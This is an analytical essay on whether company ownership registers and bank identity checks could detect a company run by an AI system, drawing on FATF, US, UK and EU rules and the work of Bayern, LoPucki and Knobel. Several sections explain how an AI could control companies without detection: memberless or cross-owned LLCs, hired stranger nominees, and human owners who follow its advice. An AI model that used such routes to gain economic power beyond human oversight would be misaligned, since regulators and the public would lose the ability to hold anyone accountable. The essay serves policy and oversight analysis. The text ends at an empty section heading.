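# Could company ownership registers and bank identity checks detect a company controlled by an AI system?

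## How ownership registers and bank checks look for the person behind a company

Governments and banks look for the people behind a company mainly through ownership registers and identity checks. An ownership register is a government record of the people who own or control companies. Some countries let anyone search it, while others restrict it to the authorities. Banks and other regulated firms use know-your-customer (KYC) checks to identify a customer and the people behind it. Lawmakers designed both registers and checks to counter concealment by humans, above all money laundering. A newer possibility is the AI-controlled company, in which an AI system makes the important decisions and no human directs it in practice. Whether existing checks would detect such a company depends on what they cover and how thorough they are, which are mostly matters unrelated to AI.

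### A company, its owners and its controller

A company is a legal person, which means it can own property, sign contracts, borrow, sue and hold a bank account in its own name. Shareholders own it and directors manage it, but neither group is usually personally liable for its debts. This legal separation also allows the owners and directors on paper to differ from the people in charge. A nominee is a real person who appears as a company's owner or director but acts on someone else's instructions, for example by holding shares for a friend or signing whatever a client sends. Nominees are lawful in many places, and some corporate service providers (businesses that form and administer companies for clients) supply them as a standard service.

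Hidden controllers matter mostly because investigators need a human being to question or charge. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual US bank examiners use, states that companies are useful for laundering money because they can hide their true ownership. An investigator who traces stolen money to a company's account may find only a nominee who knows very little. Sanctions checks have the same problem, since a bank can compare only the names it holds with the names on the list. These human cases suggest that an AI-controlled company would add a further difficulty, because investigators might find the nominee, get full cooperation, and still find no human who had made the decisions.

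Ownership registers and bank checks try to identify a company's beneficial owner, who may not be the person named on paper. The standard definition comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body whose recommendations most countries follow when they write laws against money laundering. FATF (2012) defines the beneficial owner as the natural person who ultimately owns or controls a customer, or on whose behalf a transaction takes place, and includes anyone who has ultimate effective control over a company. "Natural person" is the legal term for a human being. "Ultimately" means that when one company owns another, the search has to continue through every layer until it reaches people.

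FATF sets out a sequence of steps for banks. The bank first looks for people with a controlling share of the ownership, for which the usual threshold is 25%. If nobody holds that much, or if the bank doubts that the big shareholders are really in charge, it looks for control by other means, such as a right to appoint the board, or a contract, loan or family tie that lets somebody control the company's decisions. If it still finds nobody, it records the natural person who is the senior managing official. When the search for a controller fails, the bank therefore still has a human name on file, but no evidence, such as a large shareholding, that this person controls the company.

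An invented company shows how the percentages work. Larkfield Trading sells kitchen equipment online. Two holding companies, Alder and Birch, own half of it each. Anna owns 60% of Alder and Ben owns 40%. Birch belongs to Ben, Carla and Dev in equal thirds. Carla is also Larkfield's chief executive. To find a person's indirect stake, one multiplies along each chain of ownership and then adds the chains together:

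- Anna: 60% × 50% = 30%
- Ben: (40% × 50%) + (33⅓% × 50%) = 20% + 16⅔% = 36⅔%
- Carla and Dev, each: 33⅓% × 50% = 16⅔%

At a 25% threshold, Anna and Ben are beneficial owners by shareholding, while Carla and Dev are not. The resulting stakes match an example in *CDD Rule FAQs*, guidance from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that administers the rules against money laundering. Ben is Larkfield's largest owner, though he has no majority in either holding company. A search that stopped at the first layer of ownership would find no humans.

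### Formation and the ownership filing

Larkfield is created when its founders, or a corporate service provider acting for them, file a short document with a government office. If they choose a US state, that office will probably learn nothing about Anna or Ben. In 2016, state company laws generally did not require information about beneficial owners. *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016), from the Treasury bureau FinCEN, gave this gap as one reason why the new bank duties would help law enforcement.

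Congress tried to fill the gap in 2021 with the Corporate Transparency Act, which created a Treasury database of company owners for investigators to use. The Treasury has since dropped most of the reporting requirement. U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), a press release of August 11, announced a final rule that permanently exempts US companies and US persons, following an interim exemption in March 2025. FinCEN will also delete the information US persons had already reported. Foreign companies that register to do business in the United States must still report their foreign owners. The rule took effect on August 14 (Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues, *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*). If Larkfield were formed in Delaware, it would therefore file nothing about its owners with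 the federal government.

That may change, because twenty states and the District of Columbia sued over the rule in federal court in Oregon on October 27, 2026. According to Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026), the rule exempts 99.9% of the businesses that the act covered, and FinCEN plans to finish purging their data by February 2027. The complaint's central argument is constitutional: "The executive branch cannot repeal a law by rulemaking." Singh's *Trump administration sued over rollback of corporate ownership reporting rules* (2026) quotes that line and also gives Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's defense from August, that the rule spares millions of law-abiding owners a burden without compromising national security. According to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting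 Rule*, the states want the court to throw out both the final rule and the interim one. The statute itself still stands, and on the first day of its 2026 term the Supreme Court declined to hear two challenges to it from small-business groups, according to MLex's *Corporate Transparency Act cases declined by US Supreme Court*.

In Britain the founders would have to disclose much more. Companies House, the UK registrar, publishes a register of "people with significant control". The term covers anyone who holds more than 25% of a company's shares or votes, can appoint or remove a majority of its board, or exercises significant influence or control in some other way. The company supplies this information itself. UK law does not multiply percentages along a chain, so Larkfield's filing would differ from the calculation above. If Alder and Birch are British companies, Larkfield names those two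 companies, and a searcher has to open their entries to find the four people. If they are foreign companies outside the UK regime, only Anna counts on shareholding alone, because the law treats her majority in Alder as giving her all of Alder's half of Larkfield. Ben does not count, although his economic stake is larger. A company can also declare that it has no registrable person, which the FATF fallback for banks does not allow.

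Until recently, Companies House accepted names without verifying them. Identity verification became a legal requirement on November 18, 2025 (Companies House, 2025). New directors must verify before they can form a company or join a board, and existing directors and people with significant control were given twelve months to comply. They can verify through GOV.UK One Login, the government's online identity service, or through an authorized corporate service provider (Chambers, *Companies House identity verification and economic crime compliance obligations*). Take-up was slow, according to official figures cited in *Millions of directors still unverified* (Geary, 2026). By the end of June 2026, less than five months before the deadline, 55% of directors and 42% of people with significant control had told the registrar of their verified identity. Companies House has also postponed the same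 check for the people who file documents until November 2026 at the earliest (Knights, *Companies House extends the deadline for compulsory ID checks*).

If Larkfield were a British company, Anna's identity check would confirm who she is, but not that she runs the company. Since 2024 Companies House has had the power to query and reject filings that look wrong. This gives it some ability to challenge false claims of control, but someone first has to notice the problem.

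The European Union's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, adopted in 2024, will replace a patchwork of national laws with a single text from July 10, 2027. It defines an owner as anyone who holds 25% or more of a company, directly or indirectly. Indirect holdings are calculated as in the worked example, by multiplying along each chain and adding the results. The European Commission can lower the threshold to 15% or less for riskier kinds of company. Control by other means counts separately from shareholding, and nominees have to disclose their status and the identity of the person they act for. The regulation is also clearer than FATF about the fallback. A bank that finds no beneficial owner must record this, then identify the senior managers as senior managers rather than as beneficial owners.

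In November 2022, ruling on two joined cases from Luxembourg, the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down a provision that had let any member of the public search European ownership registers. The judges held that open access interfered seriously with owners' rights to privacy and data protection and went beyond what was strictly necessary. They accepted that journalists and civil society groups working against money laundering have a legitimate interest in the data. A 2024 directive recognized that interest in law and gave member states until July 10, 2026 to arrange access on those terms. It also required them to let the bodies that run registers check what companies file, by visiting their premises if necessary. In Larkfield's case, a reporter could still look up Anna and Ben, but a suspicious customer or competitor might not be able to.

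FATF has been pushing in the opposite direction from the US government. In *FATF recommendation 24*, Open Ownership, a nonprofit that campaigns for ownership data, welcomed FATF's "significant shift" towards requiring central registers, but warned that the value of the change would depend on guidance still to come.

### Opening the bank account

Larkfield needs a bank account to send and receive money. In the United States, opening one is now the main point at which anyone asks a domestic company who owns it. Sanneh (2026), in *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks*, points out that banks had hoped to use the Treasury's database in their own checks. But their duty to ask comes from a separate 2016 regulation, the Customer Due Diligence Rule, which the rollback left in place.

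eCFR's *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers* requires the bank to identify each individual who owns 25% or more of the company, directly or indirectly, plus one individual with significant responsibility to control, manage or direct it. Larkfield would name Anna and Ben as owners and Carla as chief executive. Every ordinary company customer must name between one and five people. The American rule requires a manager's name every time, not only when the search for owners fails, so a company with fifty small shareholders, none of whom owns 25%, must still name someone.

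The bank puts its questions to whoever opens the account, perhaps a company secretary, and does not have to hear from Anna or Ben. The person opening the account certifies the answers "to the best of" their knowledge. Some commenters on the draft rule wanted it to require personal knowledge of the facts, a notary, a board resolution or a penalty for perjury. FinCEN rejected the stricter versions, saying they would slow account opening without a matching benefit. It conceded that the person certifying might not know of people who own the company through other companies or through contracts with nominal owners, and would have to rely on others to find out.

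For each person named, the bank collects a date of birth, an address and an identification number, then verifies the person's identity. It can accept a driver's license or passport, or a photocopy of one for beneficial owners. It can also call the person, compare the details with other sources or ask another bank for a reference. Under the standard in the FFIEC manual for examiners, the bank must reasonably believe that it knows the true identity of the beneficial owners, but it does not need to prove every detail. Its procedures must specify when to refuse an account, close it or report the matter if it cannot form that belief.

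These checks all test whether Anna is who she claims to be. The standard for verifying that she owns 30% of Larkfield is far lower. FinCEN advises that a bank need not investigate the ownership structure independently and may rely on what the company's representative tells it, unless it knows of facts that would reasonably call the information into question. The rule does not allow a customer to name a nominee as an owner, but it leaves the customer responsible for complying. A nominee with a genuine passport would therefore pass the identity check, and the bank would learn of the arrangement only if something else revealed it.

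British banks have a somewhat stricter duty. They must take reasonable measures to satisfy themselves that they know who the beneficial owner is, and they may not rely on the public register alone. They must also tell Companies House about any material discrepancy between the register and what they have learned. A conscientious bank would therefore notice if Larkfield had given it and Companies House different accounts of its ownership, but comparing the accounts would not reveal the lie if Larkfield had told both the same false story.

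Since February 2026, US banks have not had to ask about a company's beneficial owners again each time an existing customer opens another account, unless they have reason to doubt the information they already hold. FinCEN proposed on November 17 to make this change permanent and is taking comments until January 19, 2027, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026). The proposal would also stop banks from accepting an individual taxpayer number in place of a Social Security number, and confirm that they may ask about immigration status where other risks warrant it. These changes affect how banks identify the named people and how often they ask, but none would require a bank to find out whether those people are in charge.

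### Monitoring after the account opens

Once Larkfield has its account, the bank watches how the company uses it. The 2016 rule requires banks to understand the nature and purpose of each customer relationship so that they can build a risk profile, and to keep checking the account against that profile. This continuing search for patterns that suggest crime is called transaction monitoring. Larkfield's profile might include card payments from households, regular transfers to a few wholesalers and a payroll. A string of large round sums from an unconnected company abroad would stand out, and software or a member of staff would flag it for an analyst.

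If the analyst finds no innocent explanation, the bank sends the authorities a suspicious activity report. In the United States, banks must generally report transactions of $5,000 or more that appear to involve criminal money, have no apparent lawful purpose, or are out of character for the customer. The bank normally has 30 days to file after first detecting the facts, and it may not tell the customer about the report. US reports go to FinCEN, where investigators can search them.

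Monitoring can give a bank grounds to ask again who a company's beneficial owners are, for example if the analyst learns that someone unknown to the bank has been giving Larkfield's instructions. Staff who suspect that shareholders arranged their stakes to stay under the reporting threshold may have to file a report on that alone. But FinCEN does not require banks to refresh ownership information at routine reviews unless a specific risk has come up, so the records for an account that raises no concerns can still list the original owners years later.

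### Existence, control and humanity

Larkfield has now answered questions from a registrar and a bank. Checks like these could show three different things: that a named person exists, that this person really controls the company, or that the controller is human. The laws above use the single phrase "beneficial owner" for all three, which works well enough as long as every controller is human.

| Check | Does the named person exist? | Does that person control the company? | Is the controller human? |
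|---|---|---|---|
| Formation in a typical US state | Not checked | Not asked | Not asked |
| UK identity verification | Yes, against identity evidence | Not checked | Shows only that the named person is human |
| Ownership filing in the UK or EU | Relies on separate identity checks | Asked; the company supplies the answer, and the registrar can challenge it | Assumed |
| Opening an account at a US bank | Yes, by documents or other sources | Asked; the bank may accept the answer unless it knows of facts against it | Assumed |
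| Transaction monitoring | Not its purpose | Only indirectly, if activity does not fit the customer | Not asked |

The right-hand column is nearly empty because the law defines a beneficial owner as a natural person. The form for beneficial owners therefore has no place to enter anything else, and a bank clerk has no reason to wonder whether something else is in control. An AI system in charge of Larkfield could not appear on the certification even if everyone involved wanted to be honest. Carla's name would go in the box for the person who manages the company, which would be correct only as far as her title goes.

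Anna's passport is good evidence that she is human, but unless she controls Larkfield, it is not evidence that Larkfield's controller is human. The bank mostly has the company's word that she controls it. No source has tested these checks against an AI-controlled company, but the rules as written seem to imply that the checks could reveal one only if someone discovered that the named humans do not make the decisions, and then asked who or what does.

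## How an AI system could come to control a company

Carla, Larkfield's chief executive, might use an AI system to draft emails to suppliers, forecast demand and suggest prices. If she reads the suggestions and rejects the bad ones, she is still running the company. Over time, she might stop reading them and sign whatever the system produces. If the system were then choosing the suppliers and setting the prices, it would control Larkfield, even though nothing in the company's paperwork had changed.

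*Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) uses a stricter test, under which an algorithm controls a company only if it makes the decisions without human participation and its human creator can no longer modify it. Larkfield would fail that test because Carla could overrule the system or cancel the subscription at any time. Legal definitions of a beneficial owner also count powers whether or not anyone uses them. But an unused power to overrule the AI is very weak evidence of who makes the company's decisions today.

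### Four cases and their beneficial owners

In May 2025, Andres Knobel of the Tax Justice Network, a group that campaigns against financial secrecy, set out four ways of combining AI with company ownership. In two of them, AI only helps with the paperwork, and the beneficial owner is the human who stays in control. Someone might use AI to invent a person, with false documents, and register a company in that name. The invented person would be much like an ordinary nominee, except that investigators could never interview them. Or someone might have AI design a batch of companies and file the forms. Knobel compares this to the trade in shelf companies, which are formed in advance and sold later.

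Definitions of beneficial ownership are hard to apply when a human registers a company but lets only an AI control it. Knobel argues that a founder with no technical background, who only paid for the AI's services, could not reasonably count as the beneficial owner on the basis of control. The law might still count the founder on the basis of ownership alone. The American bank rule already does, because its ownership test does not depend on who makes the decisions. A bank would therefore correctly record the founder's name without learning that an AI controls the company.

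In Knobel's remaining case, an AI both registers the company and controls it. A person asks an open-source AI to make money, and the AI decides to do so by setting up companies, which the person may not own any part of. Neither ownership nor control then leads to a human, so a bank following FATF's steps would have to identify a senior manager instead, if the company had one. Knobel compares this to circular ownership, in which company A owns company B and B owns A. That chain contains no human either, but someone still manages the bank accounts and signs the contracts, and investigators can look for that person. A company controlled by an AI might have no such person.

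Knobel reserves AI control for systems with "substantial autonomy", whose developers cannot always predict, explain or control what they do. This excludes simple automation such as a smart contract, a program that carries out a transaction when preset conditions are met, for example buying gold below one price and selling it above another. The human who chose those prices made the decisions in advance, much as the person who sets up a trust gives instructions for how it should work. That human therefore remains the beneficial owner, and investigators have a person to question. LoPucki would count even a simple program that runs vending machines as controlling a company, provided that no human could still change it. They disagree over whether control means having written the rules or being able to change them now.

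Knobel proposes widening the definition of a beneficial owner to include anyone who benefits from the company, especially financially. Colombia already takes account of benefits such as the right to receive dividends. The wider definition would cover a founder who gives up formal control but keeps collecting the profits. Profit is one of the motives LoPucki suggests for creating a company controlled by an AI system. Others include philanthropy, terrorism and malice, and in those cases the founder might never receive any money from the company.

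### Bayern's company without members

An AI system cannot own shares or sign a contract in its own right. No AI has legal personhood so far, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). Wyoming and the Marshall Islands recognize decentralized autonomous organizations, whose rules run partly as software, but this gives no legal status to an AI system inside one. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that an AI does not need rights of its own if it can control a company that has them.

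His construction uses the limited liability company (LLC), a common American form whose owners are called members. A private contract, the operating agreement, sets most of its internal rules, and the members do not normally have to file it with the state. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, gives four steps:

1. A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it will act as an autonomous system determines.
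3. The founder transfers to the LLC any equipment the system needs and any intellectual property that covers it.
4. The founder withdraws, leaving the company with no members.

If this works, the company keeps its legal powers, and the operating agreement gives legal effect to the software's output. The software does not need to be especially intelligent; one of Bayern's examples is an online broker of cloud computing. The company would still be subject to regulation, lawsuits and dissolution by the state, like any other.

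The fourth step is the controversial one. Bayern reports Matthew Scherer's objections in order to answer them. Scherer argues that an LLC cannot outlive its last member. New York's statute defines an LLC as an organization "of one or more persons", and Scherer infers that a company with no members is no longer an LLC. He also thinks courts would reject the whole arrangement as absurd, even if a literal reading of the statutes allowed it.

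Bayern replies that a definition cannot override a statute's operative provisions, and that New York's own dissolution rules describe situations in which an LLC survives for a time without members. Under a model act that several states have drawn on, an LLC that loses its last member has 90 days to find a new one before it must dissolve. Bayern reads this deadline as a default that the operating agreement can change. Virginia lets founders form an LLC with no members and sets no default time limit. Even a dissolved company continues to exist while someone winds up its affairs, which can take years.

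As for absurdity, Bayern asks what a court would do about such a company. Suppose an LLC controlled by a robot buys a house for $350,000, and the neighbors learn of the robot's control eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000. It is unclear what wrong the neighbors have suffered, or whether the seller should get the house back and keep the money too. Bayern adds that he needs only one state's courts to agree with him, because other states generally accept the law of the state where a company was formed.

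Bayern seems to have the stronger argument about definitions, but his evidence that a company could trade for years without members is weaker. The statutes he cites mostly deal with companies waiting for a first member or replacing a lost one, and he accepts that an inactive shelf company differs from an autonomous business. LoPucki, who wants to prevent autonomous companies, also calls Bayern's reading of the New York statute and the model act questionable.

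But the dispute may not matter much in practice, because Bayern has two alternatives in which the company still formally has members. In the first, a founder creates two LLCs, makes each the sole member of the other, and then withdraws from both. LoPucki accepts that this would probably work in all or nearly all US states. In the second, the company has human members who cannot realistically act. Bayern imagines 1,000 strangers, each paid a small sum to join, under an agreement that requires 990 of them to consent to any change. If 20 have promised in advance to vote no, at most 980 votes are available, so the members cannot change the software's instructions.

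Under any of these structures, the bank's form would still name a human. A company with no members would have to name a manager to a US bank, and LoPucki expects that such companies could hire human agents to open accounts and appear in court. Bayern's purest structure is presumably also one of the more conspicuous, because a small company with no human owner is unusual enough to invite questions. Bayern also mentions the cruder option of running the company without members while falsely naming one. That would be hidden AI control, and it depends on a lie that someone could expose.

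The law professor Daniel Gervais and John Nay discussed the idea in a 2023 *Science* article, "Artificial intelligence and interspecific law". *With AI-Managed Corporations on the Horizon*, Vanderbilt Law School's summary of the article, describes the memberless LLC as an existing legal framework that AI could use, and warns that such an entity could end up outside human control if lawmakers fail to deal with it. In a newspaper piece on the same theme, Gervais and Nay note that an LLC can lose its human owners unintentionally, for example if all the partners die. They want developers to teach AI systems to obey the law.

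*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) describes a similar accident involving an automated newsletter that gathers articles, emails them to subscribers and handles its own payments. If the record of who owned it were lost, the newsletter would keep coming out. An investigator might then find no owner, even though nobody had set out to hide anything.

### Corporations and other countries

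Bayern thought that his method could not work for an ordinary corporation, because corporation statutes require a board of human directors. LoPucki disagreed and tested the idea in Delaware, where the law puts a corporation under a board "except as may be otherwise provided" in the statute or the corporation's own certificate. He formed BA 230 Corporation with a certificate stating that it would have no board and that a company called BA 230 LLC would manage it instead. Delaware's Secretary of State granted the charter, which shows that the filing office would accept a corporation with no human directors. The experiment did not test how a court would treat such a corporation, and it did not involve putting an AI in charge.

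Bayern then argued that the model corporation act used by many other states allows the same result through a shareholder agreement, and that partnerships can consist entirely of companies. He also checked eight jurisdictions outside the United States, listed here from most to least receptive to algorithmic control: the Cayman Islands, the Ras Al Khaimah free trade zone in the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom, China, Germany, Japan, India and Switzerland. All eight require a company to have at least one member or shareholder from the start, so his memberless company would fail there, but they allow that owner to be another company. The UK and Switzerland prohibit two companies from owning each other, while most of the others do not.

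Six of the eight also require at least one human in a formal role. LoPucki argues that these humans rarely need to exercise judgment. His main example is India, where a limited liability partnership made up entirely of companies must designate two human partners, but the statute only makes them responsible for filings and compliance, and liable for penalties. An algorithm could instruct them, and the partnership could replace them if they refused. He makes exceptions for Switzerland, where managing directors cannot delegate their duties of overall management, and China, where a supervisor serves a fixed three-year term.

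The law almost everywhere requires human directors to act in what they believe are the company's best interests. LoPucki argues that many take orders anyway, and he cites two nominees who each appeared as director of more than 4,000 companies. Someone on that many boards can hardly think carefully about each company. It is a small inference that such a director might not notice or care if the instructions came from software.

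LoPucki surveyed the law as of 2018, and some details will have changed. He complained that a US bill requiring companies to identify their controllers had been stuck in Congress for nine years. He argued that without such disclosure, governments would also struggle to detect algorithmic control. Congress later passed a disclosure requirement, but the Treasury has since exempted domestic companies, so his complaint largely applies again.

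### A lawful owner who follows the AI

All these constructions are meant to remove humans from a company or make them powerless, but an AI system could gain control of one much more simply. Suppose Anna buys out the other owners of Larkfield, becomes its only director and opens a new bank account in person. She then asks an AI system what to do about every important matter, and does what it recommends. She has no secret partner, signs no unusual agreement and keeps the profits.

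Bayern argued similarly on the Oxford Law Blogs (2019) that, since everyone accepts companies with a single member, one cooperating human is enough to authorize software that is autonomous in practice. But he considered this arrangement fragile, because the sole member can change the rules at any time and take the company's money. Under LoPucki's definition, it would not count as AI control.

That objection is fair as a matter of law, but how far it holds in practice depends on why Anna goes along with the AI. If its advice earns her more than her own judgment would, she has a reason to continue, and after a few years she may not understand the business well enough to run it without help. She could still override the system in principle, but an observer could no longer predict much about what Larkfield will do next from her decisions. More people would probably choose this arrangement than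 Bayern's, because Anna keeps her company while his founder gives it up. Whether current AI systems can run a business well enough for this is a separate question.

The lawful owner matters most for detection because every document can be true. Anna really does own 100% of Larkfield and is its director. She is probably not a nominee in the legal sense, since rules on nominees apply when there is another person behind the one named, and an AI is not a person. If the bank asks who controls the company, she can answer "I do" without lying. A human nominee, by contrast, is hiding someone who may leave traces, such as payments to a relative or a second signature. The evidence of AI control would be in Anna's exchanges with the system and in how often she departs from its advice. That information is not collected for the ownership register or when a bank account is opened.

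This route also makes it clearest which human to hold responsible. If Larkfield cheats its customers, investigators can question Anna, and a court can seize her profits or ban her from running companies. But investigators may not learn from her why the company did what it did. A prosecutor who has to prove that she intended a fraud could find that she approved a plan she had barely read.

### State laws against AI personhood

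According to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), legislators in 12 US states have introduced bills since 2022 declaring that an AI is not a person, and such bills have become law in four: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in 2026. Tennessee's bill became law on April 28, according to the legislation tracker FastDemocracy. It excludes artificial intelligence, algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine" from the definition of "person" throughout the state code. Oklahoma's House passed a bill on AI consciousness by 94 votes to 2 in March, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

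These laws have little immediate effect because AI systems already lacked legal personhood. They mainly stop judges from recognizing it later. AI Frontiers also points out that they leave open whether something that is not a person can run a corporation. This matters because in Bayern's construction the company is the legal person, so the AI doesn't need to be one. According to *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026), no jurisdiction had passed a law specifically on the formation of companies by algorithms as of May 2026.

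Some bills would go further. Ohio's House Bill 469 would bar AI systems from serving as an "officer, director, manager, or similar role" in any company and would void any such appointment. A Missouri Senate bill has nearly the same wording, but the only AI provision Missouri's legislature passed this year was a ban on advertising AI as able to provide therapy, according to Ungovr's *Missouri* (2026). The effects in this table are inferences from the wording of the laws and bills.

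| Route to AI control | Effect of a law that AI is not a person | Effect of a ban on AI as officer, director or manager |
|---|---|---|
| LLC with no members | Little, because the LLC is the legal person | Could void the software's authority, if a court treats the operating agreement as an appointment |
| Two companies that own or manage each other | Little, for the same reason | Unclear, because the appointed manager is a company |
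| Human directors who take an AI's instructions | None | Probably none, because humans hold the offices |
| Lawful owner who follows an AI | None | None |

Another provision of Ohio's bill could matter more to a founder who withdraws. As quoted in *Ohio House Bill 469*, a commentary on the bill, it would attribute assets associated with an AI system to whoever is responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. This might again link a memberless company to a human. The commentary also raises the problem of companies formed in other states. If Ohio deferred to the state of formation, as is usual, a founder could form the company elsewhere, perhaps in Delaware. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reports that the state is considering a law to let AI agents manage companies.

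In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) want the law to require natural persons to control AI systems themselves. That would reach beyond company offices, but someone would still have to decide whether Anna's unused power to say no counts as control. A bill from Kentucky state representative Adrielle Camuel avoids that question. It would confirm that an AI is not a person and that nobody can use one as a shield from criminal liability, according to James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*. Anna could then not escape a charge by blaming the AI, but the bank would be no more likely to learn that she had been following its instructions.

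## The case that a false human owner would be exposed

Anna could tell her bank the truth because she owned Larkfield. A company with no human owner would have to admit that or name a false one, and LoPucki thinks this could expose it. He argues that requiring companies to disclose their beneficial owners is probably the best way to detect those controlled by an algorithm.

### Admit it or name somebody

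LoPucki argues that under a disclosure rule, an AI-controlled company must either admit that an algorithm controls it or fraudulently report one or more humans as its beneficial owners. If it lies, criminal investigators can consider whether the people it reported could plausibly be in control, then confront anyone who seems an unlikely owner. LoPucki expects this to work because investigators say that the front men of human criminals usually confess.

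If companies must name their owners, a company controlled by an AI system would have to give a false name instead of leaving a blank. LoPucki points out that the missing information would not arouse suspicion in a state that asks nothing about owners. A false name is easier to expose because somebody had to supply it and the person it belongs to can answer questions.

Suppose an AI system controls Larkfield and the company reports Ella as its only owner. Ella is a student who answered an online advertisement and gets $300 a month. An investigator could ask her where the start-up money came from, why Larkfield changed wholesalers in March and what it pays for a frying pan. Someone who ran the business would know most of this. Her bank statements would also look odd, since the owner of a company making $200,000 a year would probably take out more than $300 a month.

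Wrong answers don't prove that an owner is false, though. Many honest owners leave the work to a manager, and someone who inherited Larkfield last year might know no more about frying pans than Ella does. The test only gives investigators a reason to keep asking questions. It also comes fairly late, because LoPucki has them apply it to companies they already suspect for some other reason.

LoPucki's two options also leave out a lawful owner like Anna, who has nothing to confess, so the argument applies only where the named owner is a nominee. LoPucki doubts that enough countries would adopt disclosure rules to make them effective. If enough did, his case would depend heavily on the claim about confessions.

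### What investigators said about front men

That claim comes from *The Puppet Masters* (van der Does de Willebois, Halter and colleagues, 2011), a study for the Stolen Asset Recovery Initiative, a joint program of the World Bank and the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime. The study covers 213 investigations of large-scale corruption from 80 countries, dating back to 1980. In 150 of these cases, a company, trust or similar structure had helped to conceal who owned the assets. The 150 cases involved 817 such structures and roughly $56.4 billion. More than two-thirds of the 150 cases used a surrogate, meaning somebody who stood in for the real owner or manager.

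Some surrogates were professionals, such as lawyers or corporate service providers, who in effect rent out their names. A client might pick one at random, based on price and secrecy, and the professional relies on an indemnity and on knowing little for protection. Nearly half of the investigations involved amateurs, whom the study calls front men. The real owner chooses a front man because he already trusts him, and the front man claims the company as his own. Augusto Pinochet, the former president of Chile, used companies that named his son and daughter as owners, and others controlled by a lawyer with ties to him. Kenneth Rijock, a money launderer who became a financial crime consultant, has searched high-school yearbooks for suspects' childhood friends.

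Investigators told the researchers that they would rather deal with front men than with lawyers or banks. A lawyer can invoke professional privilege, and secrecy laws may stop a bank from answering, but a front man has neither excuse because he is supposedly running his own business. When the police pursue him, he usually gives up and cooperates. "It's not like they're under a Mafia code," one investigator explained. His confession is useful mainly because he can also identify the person he was fronting for and help build the case.

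This is the general impression of people who do the work, and the study gives no figure for how many front men confessed or how quickly. The researchers sent a questionnaire to nearly 200 people and received 42 replies. Counting meetings and interviews, they consulted more than 77 investigators and other experts from 33 jurisdictions. The corruption cases have a different weakness, because they come mainly from court and government documents, which would rarely mention a front man whom nobody ever questioned. A large share of the documents are American or British, and the researchers excluded cases in which they found no evidence of a misused company.

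The study opens with a case in which investigators could not find out who controlled a British shell company. In 2002 Kenya had agreed to pay the company €31.89 million for a passport printing system, about five times what a French firm had bid.

LoPucki acknowledges in a footnote that the finding about confessions excludes professional providers. If an AI-controlled company used one, investigators would question someone with a contract and perhaps a claim to legal privilege. A regulated provider should at least hold identity documents for its client, but these would presumably lead to another human's name.

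### What a hired stranger could confess

An AI system has no relatives or school friends to use as nominees, so it would presumably have to hire a stranger over the internet, as some AI systems have already done for ordinary jobs. No source has studied how nominees of this kind behave. A stranger has less reason than a cousin to stay loyal and might confess more readily, but would also know much less. Investigators described the same problem to van der Does de Willebois and colleagues in cases with human controllers. Some intermediaries were low-level helpers who, even when they had a reason to cooperate, could offer only a mobile number or an email address that had since changed.

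Suppose Ella confesses at once and hands over a name, a few voice recordings and a record of her monthly payments. The investigators now know that she does not run Larkfield, and they can reasonably infer that somebody or something else does. But her evidence does not show that the controller is an AI, since a human living abroad could have left the same name, voice and payments. The investigators would probably go on looking for a human, because all their previous cases involved a human controller.

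Ella might have guessed that she was working for an AI, perhaps because her employer replied within seconds at any hour. This would be weak evidence, because a human can use AI to write the messages while making every decision himself, and a criminal might want the police to think a machine was responsible. To establish that an AI controlled Larkfield, investigators would need evidence of what made the decisions, such as records from the computers the system ran on.

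For many purposes, banks and prosecutors would not need to establish whether a person or an AI controlled Larkfield. A US bank that cannot satisfy itself about the company's owners may have to close the account in either case. Prosecutors might be able to charge Ella, the nominee, over a false filing. Larkfield could therefore lose its account and its nominee without anyone learning that an AI had run it. That would matter afterwards, because nobody would think to look for the AI system or for other companies under its control.

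### Why nominees are risky to rely on

Investigators who answered the questionnaire for *The Puppet Masters* said that they could get past nominee shareholders and directors because nominees are human. Their best tools were powers of compulsion, including subpoenas, searches and orders that forbid people to tip off a suspect. An investigator could therefore subpoena Ella, even though it is impossible to subpoena an AI system.

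Ella could also steal from the company. On paper she owns Larkfield, and the bank will take her instructions. If she emptied the account, the AI system could hardly have Larkfield sue her without explaining to a court why the money was not hers. Human controllers can reduce this risk by choosing people who trust or fear them. An AI system that hired strangers would probably find it harder to win trust or inspire fear, although this too is an inference from human cases.

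Controlling more companies generally means depending on more people. Suppose each nominee has a 5% chance per year of coming to the authorities' attention, whether by confessing, quarreling over money or getting into unrelated trouble. With ten nominees and independent risks, the chance that at least one does so is about 40% within one year (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and about 79% within three. The 5% is invented, and the risks would not be fully independent, but the calculation shows why a large network would be harder to hide than a single company.

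If one nominee served all ten companies, there would be fewer potential witnesses, but one confession could expose all ten. The arrangement would also be easier to notice. Investigators and bank compliance officers told van der Does de Willebois and colleagues that company registers help them spot patterns, such as a person who is director of a large number of companies but is not a service provider. A register can show this even if nobody has checked who controls the companies.

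### North Korea's remote workers

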